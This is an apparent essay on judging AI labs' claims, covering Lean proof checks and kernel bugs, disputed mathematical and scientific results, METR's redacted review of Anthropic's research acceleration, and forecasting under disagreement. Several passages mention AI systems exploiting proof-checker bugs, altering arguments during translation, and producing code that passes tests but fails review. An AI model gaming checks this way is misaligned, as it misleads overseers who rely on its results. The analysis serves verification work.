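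A more serious failure had come in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure for whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel itself and used no suspicious axioms. It also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel that people use as a second check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs and the proof happened to exploit both. The copy of nanoda was a week old, and its developers had already fixed the bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

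Experts disagree about what a second kernel adds. Paulson (2026) says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that fooling both programs took two separate bugs, so a second kernel still helps if people keep it up to date. His argument is stronger for honest mistakes. If each kernel independently missed one bad proof in 1,000, both would miss only one in a million. But the errors of an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted aren't random, and it may find the rare bad proofs that both kernels accept.

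Lean's developers have since made it easy to recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others, using a command released in October (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of the new kernels under close supervision, along with a proof that this kernel's rules cannot lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two kernels are not entirely independent. A fault in the compiler could still cause errors, so the developers translated the new kernel into another programming language to guard against this.

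Running a proof through more kernels cannot catch a misleading definition. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny Lean files, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. All seven built successfully. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and replaying the proof through a kernel exposed another. The other three files relied on altered definitions and passed every automatic check, so only someone who read the definitions could see what was wrong.

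### The matrix multiplication theorem

OpenAI's theorem that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 has had both main kinds of check. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof in about 258,000 lines of Lean code, and two programs, the official kernel and nanoda, accepted it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The formal statement is short enough for a person to judge. Maier, who read it, describes a model in which a program may add, subtract and multiply, each operation counts as one unit, and the exponent is the lowest growth rate that any such program can achieve. OpenAI also packaged the statement for a tool called Comparator, which confirms that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses no extra axioms.

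The written paper claims slightly more than the Lean code proves. Its result also covers programs that use division, although Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The paper also says that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 2.8 million for 1,000-by-1,000 grids. Lean has checked the exponent, but the 2.8 million figure depends on the written paper.

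The machine check also did not cover one important consequence. In *New Scientist*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that part of the paper implies a new limit on ordinary computer circuits. OpenAI had proved the limit in Lean for a special kind of network and explained the step to ordinary circuits only in prose. Go Check Yourself gives a Lean proof of that step.

The outside re-proofs cover the half of the theorem showing that 9/4 is attainable. Rafael Pass gave a new constructive proof, and Houxi Lü extended the key step to more number systems. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that the bound holds in every field, meaning every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. People who re-prove a result work from the statement as they understand it, so they are unlikely to repeat a mistake in someone's formal definitions or rely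 on a kernel bug.

They can also learn things that a machine check can't show. Amanov and colleagues showed that this method can't give an exponent below 9/4. A better method might still have done so, which is why the other half of the theorem, published in November, was needed. That half has been machine-checked, but no one has re-proved it yet.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite at a point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this can happen, and published a written proof and a Lean version. The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize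 problem* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's result settles the two that say a smooth flow can break down.

The Lean check came before publication. OpenAI's agents finished the proof on 5 September, and its GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on launch day that the check had given mathematicians confidence in the result and that further scrutiny would follow. A day later, TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that outside mathematicians would review the paper.

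TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted that the Clay Institute had not yet accepted the result. The institute's rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years, so the lack of acceptance is not evidence against the proof. OpenAI has also said it won't claim the prize.

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) published a detailed outside critique, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, in which they argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if the kernel accepts what it writes, even if it changed the argument. The written proof could then contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids.

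Despite this objection, the theorem is proved if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, however badly the paper explains it. But people who read the paper to understand why the fluid breaks down, or to reuse a step in other work, can't assume that Lean has checked the argument they're reading.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, even one that could solve the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers can't solve. This rules out an algorithm that correctly translates every possible text, but a mathematician can still read one formal statement and decide whether it matches the problem the Clay Institute posed.

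### Is the discovery new?

A proof checker verifies that a proof is correct but doesn't check whether the theorem is already in the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems. Lean proofs of all ten would have confirmed that the solutions were correct, but would not have exposed the mistake, which was the claim that they were new. That took mathematicians who knew the literature, such as Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems.

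A literature search is conclusive only when it finds an earlier solution. Suppose 30% of the problems on such a list already have a forgotten solution, and a careful search finds it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an old solution exists falls to about 8% (0.06 / 0.76). That is low for one problem, but among 100 such problems, about eight would already have been solved.

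Correct work can be valuable without being new, provided the lab describes it accurately. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents took eleven days to do a task for which Buzzard holds a five-year grant, and that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. We do learn a good deal from it about how fast AI can formalise a known proof, which is what Anthropic had claimed.

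### Did the AI do it without help?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

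This casts doubt on whether the discovery was new and unaided, but not on whether the enzyme system is real. If the Copenhagen team found the system first, Anthropic's discovery wasn't new, though an independent second discovery would still show what the agents could do. If information from the team reached the agents, or people steered them, the agents didn't make the discovery unaided. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

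Anthropic told *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. If true, that rules out the most direct ways for the Copenhagen work to have leaked. The statement doesn't address how much people guided the agents. To judge that, an outsider would need the instructions staff gave, the leads they told the agents to drop, and the number of earlier searches that found nothing.

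The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year using AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He also asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

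OpenAI agrees that it started after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations. But The Pioneer reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. That answer is less reassuring than Anthropic's.

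The rumour could have helped even if no data leaked. People give up on hard problems partly because they can't tell whether a solution is within reach, and a report that somebody has succeeded makes it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars trying. Both projects used Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), but a machine check of either proof can't show where the proof's ideas came from.

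Only the labs have the records that would settle these disputes. A trusted outsider could examine training data, prompts and access logs without publishing them. If labs don't allow this, they can still release more of their prompts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs in its October collection.

### What did it cost, and could the system do it again?

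OpenAI said that up to 10,000 agents at a time worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens of text (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). It put the cost at millions of dollars. That is consistent with the token count, since 130 billion tokens would cost $2.6 million at $20 per million. But both figures come from OpenAI, so comparing them is not an outside check. The model was unreleased, so nobody outside the company could run it to check the cost.

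A discovery can look cheaper than it was when its reported cost leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI had its model attempt all six unsolved Millennium problems, but the figure of 130 billion tokens covers only Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result in the company's October collection took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to $100–1,000. They also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. If the average covers only those 372, and each failure cost as much as a success, then including the failures makes the cost per result nearly 11 times higher, at about $1,100–11,000.

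The number of attempts also matters for the claim of general ability. The model produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI says 63% of those results are full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. This is an extraordinary record on open problems, but the model usually failed. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and the two figures can't both describe how the model would do on a new open problem. The difference probably depends on which problems people chose.

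The collection is still much better evidence of general ability than a single theorem. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through many cases. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders chose new problems, ran the system once on each and published every outcome. Private benchmarks such as FrontierMath do this for questions with known answers.

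### Does the result matter outside the lab?

Readers often add their own claims about a discovery's effects on the world. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Lean had checked the proofs.

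The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For example, at n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. Even 10³⁰ steps could be far too many to carry out, so a correct proof of the growth rate doesn't establish whether a bank's codes are safe. That depends on whether the attack applies to the exact system the bank uses, at the key size it uses.

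A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined that question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack does not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new codes. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards. These are judgements about current attacks, so a better algorithm could overturn them, though the proofs that Lean checked would remain valid.

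### Official marks and hired markers

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's official coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own.

The difference could have mattered because 35 was also the lowest score for a gold medal that year. Both systems got the full seven points on five problems, so one point less would have lost them the gold. If a stricter marker had an independent 10% chance of taking a point off each solution, each system would have had a 41% chance of losing the medal (1 − 0.9⁵).

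Only DeepMind's score became official, but neither result has been overturned. OpenAI published its solutions, so any mathematician could mark them again without relying on the medallists. Official marking made DeepMind's score more reliable, but neither set of markers could tell from a finished solution how much computing power the lab had used or whether it had picked the best of many attempts.

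### How independent is the checker?

Who pays for a check matters more when outsiders can't repeat it, as with a private benchmark or a panel's judgement. Buzzard couldn't compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on his own computer, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. His reliance on Anthropic's machine would be a serious weakness if his word were the only evidence, but anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check.

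**Who picks the tasks?** A lab that chooses its own problems can favour the ones its system handles well. In mathematics, the same worry applies to the formal statement of a problem. Ideally, someone outside the lab should write it before anyone has a proof. Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean can supply such statements if outsiders have read them carefully.

**Which model did the checker test?** The version of a model that earns a score may not be the one people can use, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. Outsiders can check the Navier–Stokes proof, but they can't rerun the discovery because OpenAI used an unreleased model.

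**Who can block publication?** Go Check Yourself and Bastounis and colleagues used public files and didn't need anyone's permission to publish. An evaluator working inside a company, as METR has at Anthropic, may depend on the company for access and need its approval for what is made public. If a lab commissions five checks and releases only the one that passes, it is again reporting the best of several attempts.

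Independence from the lab is not enough if the checker makes the same mistakes. Nobody paid lean4lean's author to overlook the kernel bug, but the copied design overlooked it anyway. Each of the main kinds of check also has weaknesses that an honest and independent checker can't remove:

| Check | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement differs from the paper's claim; the proof adds an axiom or exploits a bug |
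| Unpublished test questions | The model can solve problems it hasn't seen | The questions leak or contain errors; the topics are too narrow |
| Outside rerun | The released model gets about the same score in a stated test setup | The host or scaffold lowers the score; leaked questions inflate both scores |
| Official grading | The answers meet the same standard as people's | Graders see only the finished answers, so they can't judge cost, attempts or human help |
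| Expert panel | What the result means for systems in use | Members share a blind spot; new work overtakes their judgement |
| Replication by another team | The finding doesn't depend on one lab's data, methods or luck | The second team reuses the first team's data or copies its mistake |

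## What should a forecaster do when the checker cannot publish its evidence?

A forecaster should move towards the checker's conclusion, but less than if the evidence were public, and should work out which parts of that conclusion outsiders can test. This question became pressing in November 2026, when METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic has kept most of METR's best evidence secret. Five days after the estimate, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027.

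### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's team did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff there between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, which METR neither used nor asked to use, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse any request, but METR got more access than it expected.

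METR is funded by donations and took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could tell readers when information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of what might slow the company down. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers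 go faster.

Anthropic could hide METR's evidence but not its conclusion. That is an advantage over a press release, because a lab that studies itself can shelve an unwelcome result. But Anthropic could still influence what METR looked at. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticised the redactions.

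Some critics had rejected the arrangement before the assessment came out. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, which could compel Anthropic to act, but weaker reasons to doubt the estimate, since people with friends at a company can still measure it correctly.

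### How solid is "twice as fast"?

Most of the METR team judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical assumptions.

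Those choices greatly affect the answer. Anthropic estimated the change itself after announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April, and *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that its result depended on where it put the bend in the line. Growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The last figure is so high mainly because a short period containing one big jump gives a very steep line. Later models have helped by lengthening that period. A reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a smaller increase in slope.

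| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic in April, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and then a new slope | 1.63 |

Every figure is above 1, so there is little doubt that the index sped up. How much it sped up is much less certain, and METR thought most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

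METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling is an artefact. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the comparison misses some of their progress. The index also covers only some kinds of work, so a doubling on it is not a doubling of AI progress in general. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index has more coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch AI's, which relies more on hard mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index because he thinks coding matters more to whether AI can speed up its own development.

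Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. But Anthropic supplied the scores for the unreleased models, and nobody outside the company can rerun them. The best public evidence for a lasting acceleration is therefore still partly self-reported, even though METR did the analysis.

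### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

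Outsiders can partly examine the arguments about computing power and the index, but not the argument for 80%, because METR's reasons for it are redacted (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the full text.

The best sceptical reply, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), concerns this part of the assessment. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody attributed this to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly, but not until late 2025. If reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI assistance had doubled it again, the leading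 models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Each company instead seems to have doubled its pace only once, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning models later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first part of this account. It reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. The second part is also compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace up since then.

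Cotra argues that AI is contributing to Anthropic's faster pace. As researchers find the easy improvements, each new one takes more work, so a faster pace requires research effort to grow faster too. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so AI must be supplying more and more of the effort. This is plausible, but the argument is weakened by nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI, whose pace stayed high after 2024, including when AI could do much less research. A new training method can evidently provide improvements for quite a while before they run out. I expect the redacted evidence to bear on this, but an outsider has to choose between a good public argument and METR's judgement of data it cannot show.

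### Why staff are poor judges of their own speed

The assessment's most striking number by far comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. In October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR had learned to be careful in 2025, when it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after doing the work, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

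One reason may be that AI-written code can look finished when it is not. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small test of an AI agent on some of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. A programmer who stops timing the work when the tests pass will leave out the time spent on repairs.

The 2025 trial is no longer good evidence that AI slows programmers down, though it remains good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data from a follow-up, in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had started to hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which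 removed some of the tasks where it helped most.

Counting output avoids that problem but can overstate productivity, because AI makes it easy to write more code than anyone needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

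Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time between an idea and a better model is spent on people's work and the other half on training runs that AI can't shorten. Making the people 12 times faster reduces the total to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was, so Anthropic improves its models about 1.8 times as fast.

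Cotra does a more careful calculation in the other direction, from the company's pace to its staff's speed. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Other reasonable assumptions make it nearer two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty. Finding better methods also takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

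speedup in methods = √(speedup in researchers' work)

so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for the fact that improvements get harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten, which is close to the staff's 12.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model's range changes a lot with how much researchers' work counts. If it counts for 70% instead of half, the range is about three to five. If it counts for 30%, the range is 10 to 39. In this model, a poll answer of 12 is compatible with a doubling, but so are many other answers.

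### When the conclusion is better than the argument

METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's own risk reports, and these reviews show what an outside reader of private material can add.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot without fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

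METR nevertheless accepted it. By then METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any important field. An outsider could have reached the same conclusion in the same way without trusting either organisation very much. An outsider can't do that with the 80% figure in November. The February report already depended heavily on private evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers had not considered whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

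The August report is a more striking case because METR read both a public and a private version. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

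Although the public wording was not false, a forecaster who read it would have thought a speedup of two or more much less likely than Anthropic did in private. The difference matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

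METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the main conclusion, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic would hardly have chosen this mixed verdict, and nobody could have reached it from the public version.

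### From a twofold pace to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration AI had caused, because only that part can feed on itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Splitting the doubling in proportion gives nearly the same answer:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Using the same formula, a forecaster can see how much depends on the two numbers METR was least sure of.

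| Total speedup | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

The lowest figures would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But a speedup of 1.7 shocked the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team calculated that AI's acceleration of research was now five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". In August, it had judged overall progress to be somewhat behind the scenario.

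All the authors then moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI that could replace the best human researchers) to 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They said METR's assessment was the biggest of many influences. They also published the dates that several methods gave.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
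| Extend self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's model with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The last method, keeping only the runs that match a speedup of 1.7, deserves the most suspicion because it treats the 1.7 as certain. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, either the model or the report of the event may be wrong. Someone who fully trusted the model would start with odds of about 24 to 1 against a speedup of 1.7. If METR's finding were seven times as likely with such a speedup as without it, the chance of that speedup would rise to about 23%.

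If the team did not fully trust the model, which would be reasonable, then the few surviving runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The team looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no firm conclusion. It found that the date became later if the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. It warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The simpler methods don't depend on the model in the same way, and most of them still point to 2027. But two of them use Anthropic's internal figures or people's own estimates of their speed, so those two are not separate confirmations.

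The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *"I was seriously wrong"*, a Nextgov/FCW article published that November. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He argued that people inside the labs had been saying much the same thing for some time, and that anyone surprised by the assessment had been giving them too little weight.

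### How far to move

A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. The company might announce a doubling 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it weren't, since fast progress attracts investors. METR might be just as likely to report a real doubling, but report one only 15% of the time if it hadn't happened, because it saw the data and a bad mistake would damage its reputation. If critics could also examine the data, the chance of a false report surviving might fall to 5%.

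| Source of the claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's press release | 2 | 46% |
| METR, with most evidence secret | 5.3 | 70% |
| METR, with the evidence open to critics | 16 | 87% |

These numbers are invented, but I think their order is right and the gaps between them are about the right size. People should give METR's word a good deal more weight than Anthropic's. Secrecy still makes claims less trustworthy, mostly the ones that critics would have tested hardest.

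Anthropic's agreement with METR adds little to this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the company's head of UK and Ireland told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with them. But both organizations were looking at the same data. Anthropic also had reasons to welcome the finding, which appeared shortly before its planned share sale and supported its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. Its August wording suggests that it can also have reasons to understate the speedup, so it is hard to say whether it had more reason to overstate or understate it here.

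How far to move an AGI date is a separate question, because the forecasts for 2027 depend on three claims: that the doubling at one company happened, that AI was its main cause, and that the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. If a forecaster gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 34%. After reading METR's assessment, someone who expected AGI around 2045 could reasonably put much more weight on the late 2020s without making 2027 their central date.

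The forecaster can also write down what each view predicts. Before the acceleration, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year, and METR's trend line now rises by about 29 points a year. If the new pace continues, Anthropic's best models should gain 14 or 15 points in the next six months, against about eight at the old pace. One release won't settle the question, because the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about eight points in two months. Epoch AI's ordinary index is a cross-check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tasks. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should also bend upwards again, whereas under nostalgebraist's explanation it should stay roughly straight.

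Tests of public models are only a limited help with this, because they can show that AI has become capable of speeding up research, but not how much it has done so inside one company. Kinniment and colleagues also warned in the title of their November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

None of this would replace a second look at the secret evidence. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the assessment, that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Even if the evidence can't be published, other readers could examine it in confidence. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused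 on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the committee gets one and has experts who can assess it, their view of the 80% figure would be worth more than another forecast that takes the figure as given.

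## How should one person form a view when the groups disagree?

In December 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2030, and LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, if it comes this century. Different definitions explain part of that range, but well-informed people who answer the same question also disagree, and nobody can yet check who is right. A reader has to decide how much weight to give each opinion, including their own.

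Philosophers have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it ("epistemic peers") but reach different conclusions.

### The case for meeting in the middle

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and another is just as confident that it's $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks that if two weather forecasters have the same data and equally good records, and one gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%, each should move towards the other's forecast.

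Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a general rule called the equal weight view. When an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand if you had been told only that the two of you would disagree. That is 50% if the adviser is your peer, and 20% if you think the adviser would be right in 80% of your disagreements.

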